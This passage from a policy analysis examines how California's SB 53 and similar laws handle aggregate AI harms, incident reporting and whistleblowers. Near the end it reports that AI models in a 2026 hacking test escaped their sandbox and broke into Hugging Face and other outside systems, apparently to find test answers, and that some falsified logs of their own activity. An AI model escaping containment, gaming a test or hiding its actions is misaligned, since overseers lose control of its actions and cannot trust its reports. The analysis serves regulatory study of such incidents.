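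Families can also sue under product liability law, which makes companies pay for injuries caused by their defective products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a 14-year-old's suicide. The company later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Adam Raine's family is making similar claims against OpenAI. Product liability would do little for a rejected job applicant because it generally covers injury and property damage, but not lost income alone.

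The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against almost any unfair or deceptive business practice. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

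The probe shows that consumer law can apply to frontier developers directly, with no compute threshold and no minimum number of victims. If a company exaggerates how safe its chatbot is for children, the FTC can call that deceptive, whereas SB 53's rule on misleading statements mainly concerns catastrophic risk. But the FTC has not announced that either company broke the law. The agency also chooses its own cases, and it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Developers therefore have less reason to look for problems in advance than they would under a specific duty to test.

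### Bias that starts in the model

Hiring software often passes through several companies. A frontier developer trains a general-purpose model, a vendor uses it to build a product that ranks CVs, and an employer buys the product. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) deals with this arrangement, in which each party has a different part of the evidence.

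| | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Training data and methods, and how the model behaves in tests | Which employers use the model, and whom they reject |
| Vendor | Its own instructions to the model, and scores from many customers | The model's training data, and often applicants' race or age |
| Employer | Who applied and whom it hired | How the model works, and results at other employers |
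| Applicant | The rejection | Whether software played any part |

Suppose the model slightly marks down older applicants, so that 47% of them get through compared with 50% of younger ones. An employer with 100 applicants in each group would expect a gap of three people. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about seven, so the employer could not reliably detect the bias. The impact ratio is 0.94, well above the warning level. Across 500 such employers, with 50,000 applicants in each group, the same bias would keep 1,500 older people out of the next round, a gap more than nine times what chance typically produces. Only a company that has results from many employers, or can test the model directly, could find the bias.

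Such tests are practical. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, researchers took real applications for teaching jobs, changed the details that suggested each applicant's race and gender, and asked language models to rate the applications. The ratings differed moderately between groups. A frontier developer could run a test like this before release, though it would miss bias that a vendor or employer adds later.

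No American law described here clearly requires developers to look for bias in their models or disclose it. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois regulate developers but don't cover discrimination. Illinois's Human Rights Act does, but it applies to employers, so an Illinois employer can be liable for a bias that the model's developer had no duty to look for or disclose.

Colorado's new act comes closest to filling the gap because it requires developers to give deployers documents about a tool's known limits and risks. But the duty applies only if the developer sold, marketed or configured the tool for consequential decisions. The maker of a component is exempt if someone builds it into such a tool without the maker's "actual knowledge". A frontier developer that sells general access to its model and doesn't ask what customers build with it probably has no duties to them under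 this act, though asking could create some.

The act similarly exempts some general chatbots if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and the developer's usage policy forbids that use. If a recruiter pastes CVs into one anyway, the employer probably still has to notify applicants and explain its decision, because it intended that use. But the employer has to give details about the software's data only to the extent that the developer has supplied them, so a rejected applicant may learn little more than that the employer used a chatbot.

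A lawsuit like Mobley's might not reach the frontier developer either. Lin kept Workday in the case because employers had plausibly delegated part of their hiring to it. The employers delegated no hiring to a company that only supplied the underlying model, and that company may not know they exist.

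## Harm spread over many small incidents

A bias too slight for any one employer to notice can deny 1,500 older people a chance at a job across hundreds of employers. Physical injuries can build up in the same way, but under the single-incident rule they may never count as a catastrophic risk, however many there are.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose that a chatbot with that many users seriously harmed one in a million of them each week. The rate is only an illustration, not an estimate for any real product:

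```
1,200,000,000 users × 1/1,000,000 = 1,200 people a week
1,200 × 52                        = 62,400 people a year
```

The total would pass 50 about seven hours into the first week. But each person would use the chatbot separately, so no single event would have more than one casualty. The 62,400 injuries would therefore not meet the harm threshold, although a chemical attack that injured 51 people could.

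The example makes the single-incident rule look like the main obstacle. For the mass harms that people have tried to measure, it usually isn't.

### Suicide risk, scams and sexual images

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that October, which implies roughly 1.2 million people a week. These people were at risk, but the figure does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of them. As OpenAI pointed out, mental distress exists in every society. Many of these users would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped some of them.

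The estimate is also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledged. In a hypothetical group of a million users, 1,000 are planning suicide. A detection system finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 600 of the other 999,000, an error rate of 0.06%. It would flag 1,500 people, or 0.15% of all users, and 40% of those flagged would not be planning suicide.

Anyone counting the harm would have to start with the conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut such responses by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also tested the new model on conversations chosen because its models find them hard. The new model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because the tests were deliberately difficult, the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. OpenAI gave no figure for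 how many users were harmed.

Fraud is easier to count because victims report what they lost. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to list AI-related scams separately. It recorded 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). These losses averaged about $40,000 per complaint and made up about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims lost to all cyber-enabled crime.

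The FBI said its AI figures might be too low. They come from complaints that mentioned AI, and a victim may not realize that software cloned the voice on the phone. The "$1.4 billion" in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* is the same sum in Australian dollars. So a whole year's reported losses are below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, and they are spread across the many companies whose tools the scammers used.

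The images came from Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days from 29 December 2025. It judged 65% of them sexualized, which implies about 3 million in total, including some 23,000 that seemed to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* also gives a lower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

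With a sample that large, sampling error would typically shift the 3 million estimate by only about 30,000 either way. Classification mistakes could matter more, since CCDH used an AI tool to decide which images were sexualized. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH didn't look at users' prompts, so the total mixes altered photos of real people with pictures made from text alone. The number of non-consensual images is unknown, though it was large enough to cause an international outcry.

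| | Suicide risk among chatbot users | AI-enabled scams | Sexual images from Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there death, serious injury or property loss? | Possibly deaths; number unknown | Property loss, but under $1 billion reported in 2025 | No property loss; perhaps some psychological injury |
| Is it a single incident? | No | No | Arguably |
| Does it fit a listed pathway? | Probably not | Theft by false pretense is listed, but a human is usually in control | No |
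| Would it qualify without the single-incident rule? | Probably not | No | No |

SB 53's list of crimes doesn't include deliberately encouraging someone to commit suicide, though that is a crime in California, or making sexual images of someone without their consent. A blackmailer who threatens to publish such an image commits extortion, which is on the list, but the blackmailer is in control, not the AI. Grok made what its users asked for, so it didn't evade their control.

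Removing the single-incident rule would matter more for AI agents that commit crimes by themselves. Suppose an agent built on a frontier model phones people using cloned voices of their relatives and takes $5,000 from each of 300,000 victims over a year. The $1.5 billion total meets the damage threshold, and theft by false pretense is a listed crime, so only the single-incident rule might exclude these thefts. As agents become able to run scams on their own, the rule will exclude more harm.

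### What counts as one incident

As with the agent that took $40 from each of 30 million people, the developer could count this case as 300,000 incidents, while a prosecutor could count it as one fraud.

Accidents raise the same problem. Suppose a faulty update makes a frontier model that controls household robots ignore commands to stop, and the robots seriously injure 60 people in 60 homes over one weekend. The model has arguably evaded its users' control, and 60 casualties are enough, so whether the harm meets the threshold depends on how a court counts incidents. It could count 60 because the injuries happened at different times and places, or one because the same faulty update caused them all.

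Insurers and policyholders have long argued over what counts as one event, because many policies set a limit per "occurrence". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court over whether two planes hitting two towers were one occurrence or two. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, partly because the policies were worded differently. A court applying SB 53 would have even less to go on, because the law doesn't define "incident".

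Counting incidents by cause seems closer to the purpose of a law about developers, because a developer can fix one flaw for everybody at once. In the Grok case, X restricted the chatbot's ability to undress real people in pictures, and the change applied across the service. But a court would have to decide how far back to look for the cause. One can trace everything a model does to its training, so if the training run counted as the cause, all the harm the model did would be one incident.

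People who track AI incidents haven't agreed on how to count them either. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect news reports of AI incidents. One of its entries, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), treats about 3 million images as one incident. But the monitor has a separate entry with the same date about the same images, *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026).

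Lawmakers have tried several wordings.

| Text | How it treats harm from several events |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Cyberattack damage counts in one incident or "over multiple related incidents" |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | "A cyberattack or series of cyberattacks"; no single-incident rule for autonomous crimes |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | No single-incident rule |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | "A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
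| SB 53 as enacted, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | "A single incident" |

The top row comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), and the bill's final wording comes from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York added its single-incident rule in the March 2026 amendment.

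Suppose a criminal gang follows a model's precise instructions and attacks 40 water utilities over two months, doing $30 million of damage to each, or $1.2 billion in total. SB 1047 would very likely have covered this, because it counted a series of attacks on critical infrastructure and applied when a model gave people precise instructions. SB 53 doesn't cover the attacks because humans are in control. If the model had carried them out alone, SB 53 might apply, but the state would have to persuade a court that 40 break-ins over two months were one incident.

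Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* describes the bill as covering $500 million in damage "from related incidents". That is a fair summary of the part on cyberattacks. For crimes that a model committed with limited supervision, the final text did not require the incidents to be related, so the 300,000 phone scams would probably have counted.

SB 1047 might have applied to a chatbot that encouraged many suicides. The bill covered autonomous conduct by a model that matched any crime in California's Penal Code requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and it didn't say that "mass casualties" had to happen together. But it would have been difficult to apply a crime that requires intent to software, and nothing suggests that the drafters had such cases in mind.

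### The case against adding up injuries

A law that added up every injury would treat almost any popular product as catastrophic, including cars, ladders and painkillers. If a chatbot with 1.2 billion users caused one serious injury a year for every 20 million users, it would cause 60 a year. If a specialist model with a million users caused one for every 25,000, it would cause 40. The specialist model would be 800 times as dangerous to each user, but only the chatbot would exceed a threshold of 50 injuries a year.

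A rule could use the rate of injury instead of the total, but the developer would then have to know which injuries its product caused. This is extremely hard for suicide, which kills roughly 10 in 100,000 people worldwide each year. At that rate, a chatbot with 1.2 billion users would have about 120,000 suicides among them each year even if it had no effect. Raising or lowering the rate by 1% would cause or prevent 1,200 deaths a year, which is 24 times the casualty threshold but would be hard to detect among 120,000 deaths. A chat log in which the model gave terrible advice could be strong evidence in one case, but not of the chatbot's overall effect.

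These are good reasons not to add up everything that happens to a product's users, but they are much weaker reasons not to add up incidents with a known link. In the robot example, engineers could identify the faulty update and check which injuries it caused. Investigators could often trace a series of attacks to one agent in the same way. California could cover such cases by restoring "scheme, or course of conduct" and adding a phrase about injuries from the same defect. The change would still leave out today's scams, sexual images and most chatbot harm, because they would not meet the other conditions.

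A law can also apply extra scrutiny to a product because many people use it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which places additional duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Such a law can require a platform's owner to look for problems without proof that the platform has hurt anyone, let alone caused a catastrophe.

### Single reports and patterns in medicine and car safety

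Regulators of medicines and cars also deal with products that millions of people use and that rarely hurt more than a few at a time. They collect reports of individual injuries and act when a pattern appears. They treat which harms are worth knowing about as a separate question from how much harm justifies stronger action, while SB 53's definition combines the two.

In the United States, a drug company must report a serious and unexpected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning about it. This applies even if only one patient is affected and nobody has proved that the drug was responsible. For vaccines, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run a system that accepts reports from doctors, manufacturers and the public.

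That system can detect very rare harm. In April 2021 the two agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of an unusual kind of blood clot among about 6.8 million doses. That is roughly one case per 1.1 million doses, close to the invented rate in the chatbot example. The agencies reviewed the evidence and looked for more cases. Ten days later they lifted the pause and added a warning to the vaccine. Six cases would fall far below SB 53's casualty threshold, even if a single incident had caused them all.

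Analysts also have ways to look for a signal among illnesses that would have happened anyway. A common one is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of a product's reports that concern one problem with the same share for other products:

```
ratio = (reports of the problem ÷ all reports, for this product)
      ÷ (reports of the problem ÷ all reports, for other products)
```

If 40 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot concerned self-harm, compared with 100 of 10,000 about its competitors, the ratio would be 4% divided by 1%, or 4. This wouldn't prove that the chatbot was more dangerous, because it might have younger users, or a well-known lawsuit might have prompted more people to report. But it would give an agency a reason to demand the conversations and investigate. With evidence this weak, that is more sensible than imposing a fine or doing nothing.

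Bommasani and colleagues recommended a reporting system for AI in the report that Newsom used to justify signing SB 53. One advantage they saw is that regulators can learn about harms they didn't predict. Legislators, by contrast, had to choose SB 53's three pathways in advance. Bommasani and colleagues suggested requiring developers to report, allowing users to report, and having the agency that receives the reports pass them to whichever regulator has the relevant powers. For instance, a report about a scam could go to a consumer protection agency without any new AI law on fraud.

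They also wanted the first list of reportable events to be narrow, because overly broad criteria can bury important reports among trivial ones. For example, if 0.15% of 1.2 billion chatbot users showed signs of suicidal planning, a duty to report every such conversation would produce 1.8 million reports a week. A duty to report any death or hospital admission that a developer has reason to connect with its model would be much more manageable. The EU's Code of Practice already has developers report single deaths, while the American frontier laws require incident reports for a shorter list of events.

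Someone who knows about the injury still has to report it. Doctors see patients' reactions to medicines and often know what the patients have taken. A chatbot's developer can see the conversation but usually not what happened afterwards, and a doctor or coroner may never see the conversation. Even mandatory systems miss many cases, as Bommasani and colleagues warned, citing low compliance with rules on reporting vaccine reactions. Staff also cost money, and a federal system for reporting cyber incidents is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues thought the benefits would probably be far greater.

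The closest parallel to a single flaw in a widely used AI model comes from car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) takes complaints from drivers, requires manufacturers to report deaths and injuries, and can investigate a defect and order a recall. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars because a faulty ignition switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. A compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. These happened in separate crashes over many years, and no single crash came close to 50 deaths, but they all involved the same defect, which could be fixed by replacing the switch.

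The case also shows the risk of relying on reports alone. General Motors engineers had known of problems with the switch for about a decade. NHTSA had also received complaints and crash reports, but its staff twice decided against a formal investigation into the airbag failures.

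## Which warnings reach the government: incident reports and whistleblowers

People inside an AI company may know about a danger long before any official does, as the engineers at General Motors did. To get that knowledge out, SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents to the state and protects the jobs of some employees who report dangers. Both provisions depend partly on the harm threshold. The reporting rules had their first serious test in 2026, when AI agents broke into several outside organizations' computer systems.

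### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", a term that California, New York and Illinois define identically (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

| What happens | Harm required | Must it involve catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | One death or bodily injury | No |
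| The developer loses control of a frontier model | One death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, on the usual reading | Yes |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None | Yes, the deception must show that the risk has materially increased |

Developers must report weight theft or loss of control if it injures or kills even one person, so these laws don't cover only catastrophes. The statute says "bodily injury" here instead of "serious injury", so a minor injury may count, but property damage doesn't. If a household robot running on a frontier model escaped its developer's control and broke somebody's finger, the developer would have to report it. If an uncontrolled model destroyed $900 million of data and hurt nobody, the developer would have to report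 it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the statute describes.

The rule on loss of control also covers some disasters that fall just short of the harm threshold. For example, the developer would probably still have to report the injuries to 40 patients in the hypothetical hospital attack.

The wording on catastrophic risks is ambiguous. It covers harm from the "materialization" of such a risk, which Arnold and Llerena take to require the full 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But a prosecutor could argue that a risk materializes when the dangerous event happens, even if it does less harm than it could have. Under that reading, a nerve agent attack that could have injured hundreds but injured 30 would count.

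Only the rule on deception can require a report before any harm occurs. In AGORA's text of SB 53, the legislature found that timely reports would help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. But if a foreign government stole the weights of a developer's best model, the law would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to an injury.

### Deadlines and confidentiality

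A developer in California must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by taking weeks to confirm what it already has reason to believe. California's law doesn't define "discovering", so a developer there has more room to argue about when it discovered an incident. None of these deadlines requires a company to look for incidents.

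The report can be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. If the developer learns more later, it may file an amended report but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena list many questions the report could leave unanswered, such as how hard it was for the model to escape, how long the developer took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

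The public can't see the reports. The legislature exempted them from California's public records law because they might contain information that could endanger the public or compromise the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Starting on 1 January 2027, it must produce an anonymized summary of the reports each year. New York's first summary is due a year later.

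Keeping incident reports secret probably makes companies more candid, and a description of a new way to attack a hospital shouldn't be on a public website. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company reported a particular incident. The state might not receive every report either, because SB 53 lets the office accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if that rule doesn't require companies to send anything to California.

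Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Which employees SB 53 protects

Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their safety commitments. The group expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Enforcement would therefore depend heavily on whether employees feel able to talk.

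The special protection in SB 53 applies when three conditions hold:

```
the person is an employee of a frontier developer whose job includes
    assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents
AND the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows
    ( a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety
      from a catastrophic risk
      OR a violation of SB 53's rules for developers )
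AND the employee tells the Attorney General, a federal authority,
    a manager, or a colleague of the same kind who can investigate or fix it
```

Someone who tests whether models are useful for making weapons is clearly a "covered employee", and someone who sells advertising clearly isn't, but it is less clear whether an engineer who maintains the computers used for training qualifies. The July 2025 version protected both employees and contractors of large developers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), but the enacted law protects only employees.

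The second ground for a disclosure is any violation of the act, with no minimum number of victims. Violations include breaking a promise in the company's published framework, failing to report an incident, and misleading the public about catastrophic risk. If a company promised to test whether each model could help with biological weapons and then skipped a test, a covered employee could report that without showing that the model was dangerous.

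SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against covered employees for protected disclosures or using contracts to silence them, and it requires developers to tell these employees their rights. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who raises a concern monthly updates, and share concerns quarterly with their officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. A good-faith belief is enough to report through this channel.

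The burden of proof favors the employee. Suppose a company fires a safety tester two weeks after she writes to the attorney general, citing missed deadlines. She first has to show that her letter was more likely than not a contributing factor. An angry email from her manager about the letter might be enough. The company then has to show by "clear and convincing" evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. While the case continues, the court can order the company to stop retaliating, and an appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the court can also make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

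California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects employees in any job who tell a government agency about something they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53 expressly allows staff who aren't covered employees to keep using it to report violations of the act.

| What the employee reasonably believes | Safety staff | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test that its framework promised | Protected by both laws | Protected by the general law |
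| The company's hiring software illegally rejects older people | Protected by the general law | Protected by the general law |
| The model could help someone injure 200 people with a nerve agent, but the company has broken no rule | Protected by SB 53 | Not protected by either law |
| The model could help someone injure 20 people with a nerve agent, but the company has broken no rule | Not protected by either law | Not protected by either law |

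The California system does not cover the last row, a serious danger that is neither catastrophic nor illegal. For employees outside the safety teams, it also does not cover catastrophic dangers that break no rule. Contractors generally fall outside both laws unless a court decides they are employees.

In practice the gap is a little smaller. A weapon that could injure 20 people in one place could often injure 60 in another, so the employee might reasonably believe the danger is catastrophic. Sophie Luskin, a Princeton researcher, adds in Tech Policy Press that California courts let people sue if an employer fires them for a reason that violates public policy. But such a lawsuit might fail, so the option to sue offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to email the attorney general.

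### Whether the standard is too hard to meet

Luskin's article makes the fullest case against SB 53's whistleblower chapter, whose definitions she calls unprecedented in whistleblower law. The Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report financial wrongdoing, has no minimum amount of damage, and Luskin argues that a threshold of 50 casualties from a single incident is difficult to prove, arbitrary and ambiguous. She expects companies' lawyers to fight over each qualifying word, making cases slow and expensive. She also objects that SB 53 doesn't spell out back pay or compensation for a worker who wins, and that companies can still send disputes to private arbitration. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

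Some of this overstates what an employee has to show. The tester doesn't have to prove that 51 people would be hurt, only that she had reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from a risk of that size. She can be wrong about the facts and still be protected. SB 53 doesn't require any incident to have happened, so it doesn't conflict with Luskin's view that a concern shouldn't have to result in "dramatic occurrences" before a worker can raise it. The list of critical safety incidents in this chapter only determines which jobs are covered. Luskin's version of the list also leaves out deception by a model, the one kind of incident that requires no harm to people or property. An employee who reports a violation of the act doesn't have to estimate casualties.

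Her argument is stronger as a point about deterrence. A tester might think that a model could help someone release poison in an office building, and guess that this would seriously injure between 30 and 80 people. The tester would probably win a lawsuit, since it is reasonable to believe that the number might exceed 50. But she has to decide whether to report before any lawsuit, perhaps on the advice of a lawyer who has never seen a court apply the law, and many careful people in her position would stay silent. A clause that protected reports of any serious danger to public health or safety would spare her the guess, without requiring the company to do anything about risks below the threshold.

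The exclusion for lawful federal activity creates a similar problem. Luskin cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still harmed people's health. An employee who believed a lawful military use of a model could cause a catastrophe would have to rely on some other ground.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause. Earlier drafts had one, but the final law dropped it along with independent audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. MultiState describes the governor's changes as bringing the bill into line with California's SB 53. That could explain why the audits were dropped, but not the whistleblower clause, because SB 53 protects whistleblowers and doesn't require audits.

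A plausible reason is that New York needed the clause less. Since 2022, the state's general whistleblower law has protected workers in any industry who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct causing it is legal. The law also covers former employees and many independent contractors. Since January 2025, Illinois's general whistleblower law has also protected employees who report such a danger in good faith. Neither law sets a minimum number of victims.

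An engineer in a New York office who worries about a weapon that could injure 20 people may therefore have better protection than a safety specialist in San Francisco. But the New York engineer doesn't get SB 53's anonymous channel with its monthly updates, and most of the largest American developers are based in California.

A bipartisan federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would close the gap nationwide. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025, but it has not become law. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, even if they can't prove that anyone broke the law. It has no casualty or damage threshold, and it would stop companies from forcing whistleblowers' disputes into arbitration.

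### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in a closed test environment. The models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, apparently to find the answers to the test. No human told them to do this. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

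Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

The announcement led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations. Other incidents came to light over the summer, and by November the governor's office was referring to dozens.

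| Event | Did it meet California's definition? | Did it meet the EU definition? | What is known about reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July | Arguably not | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI told the public, law enforcement and the EU's AI Office |
| OpenAI agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with packages in May, some meant to steal login details | Probably not | Uncertain | OpenAI didn't report it to the AI Office |
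| Breach of an Australian government health portal in June | Probably not | Uncertain | OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office |
| Anthropic models entered outside systems on four occasions | Probably not | Uncertain | Anthropic published accounts on 30 July and in September |
| An Anthropic model took unauthorized actions online during a British government test | Probably not | Uncertain | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, reported it |

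Nobody is known to have been hurt in any of these events, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so in California only the rule on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI checked the Hugging Face case against that rule's conditions soon after OpenAI's announcement.

The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to contain them, but a model can do that without deceiving its developer, and in July it was unclear whether these models had tried to hide what they were doing. A later LawAI article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, mentions that some of the agents had falsified the records of their own activity, which makes deception easier to argue.

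The statute also excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI's test was supposed to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it describes it as expressly covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion.

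They consider the last condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The break-in injured nobody and cost little, but the condition concerns risk, not damage already done, and an unsupervised cyberattack is one of SB 53's three pathways to catastrophe. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the incident as a "warning shot" for the company and the world. That description would make it awkward for OpenAI to maintain that the incident revealed no material increase in risk.

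So the case for a duty to report was stronger by the end of August than it had looked in July, though still far from certain. It is also unclear whether the model mainly responsible was trained with more than 10^26 operations, as a frontier model must be. The usual view is that SB 53 didn't apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that none of that summer's break-ins had triggered the law. Reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether the Office of Emergency Services received one anyway.

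### What Europe's broader definition achieved

LawAI's article shows that the European Union's broader definition also came close to failing, even though OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office.

The AI Act lists the harms that make an incident serious. Only serious harm to property was plausibly relevant to Hugging Face, and "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the voluntary Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but neither is legally binding. A lawyer could also argue that this addition covers attacks *on* a model but not attacks *by* one. LawAI rejects that reading, partly because the guidelines mention models that copy themselves out of a secure environment.

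The Act applies most clearly to models on the European market, but an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public on 9 July, also took part, and LawAI argues that this brought the whole incident within the Act. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

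OpenAI's silence about RubyGems supports LawAI's concern that companies may read the duty narrowly. Europe's definition gave OpenAI a reason to report one break-in that California's probably didn't cover, but reporting in the other cases still depended on companies' interpretation or goodwill.

### The warnings that came earlier

Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because the delays happened before anyone knew there was something to report. OpenAI announced its role one day after making the connection, well within even New York's 72-hour deadline.

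Anthropic's search in July missed some test runs that had internet access. It found those runs in August, and explained in September that they included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Even if the incident had qualified, Anthropic wouldn't have been late in either state, because the deadlines in the state laws depend on what a company knows.

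In late May, a team at OpenAI saw early signs that models were getting around their restrictions, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem at the start of July didn't know how significant those signs were. If SB 53 had required a report within fifteen days whenever a model circumvented its developer's controls, whether or not anyone was hurt, the report would have been due in mid-June, about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. It might have changed nothing, because the state office would have needed to understand it and act. But writing it would at least have made somebody at OpenAI explain the problem to senior staff.

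A member of OpenAI's safety staff who raised the alarm in May would have had protection if she reasonably believed that the company was violating its own framework, which must explain how it handles models that circumvent oversight. Without such a violation, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the strange behavior she was seeing posed a catastrophic risk, which would have been hard to justify before any break-in had occurred.

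Outside testers would have had less protection. Anthropic's three incidents from July happened in tests run with another company, Irregular, after a misunderstanding left the test environment connected to the internet. Irregular's employees may have been best placed to notice the incidents, but SB 53's special whistleblower protection wouldn't cover them because they don't work for a frontier developer.

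### Proposals to widen the duty to report

Arnold and Llerena argue that California's reporting rule puts the steps in the wrong order. A developer must decide whether an incident involved deception or showed a higher risk of catastrophe before it has to report anything, yet officials often need the details in a report to answer those questions. They would require basic reports, which place little burden on companies, for a wider range of incidents and keep narrow definitions for more demanding duties. Drug regulators already make a similar distinction.

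LawAI has since proposed specific changes to SB 53. Developers would have to report events that someone can observe directly, whether or not they caused harm:

- unauthorized access to unreleased weights, or theft of them
- a model getting around its developer's controls
- a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself
- damage to critical infrastructure.

The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, not just those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The Office of Emergency Services could add new categories by regulation, demand records and testimony, and warn other developers about a shared weakness. LawAI would also replace the confidential summaries of internal risks. A company can now limit what the state learns from these summaries by assessing its risks less thoroughly.

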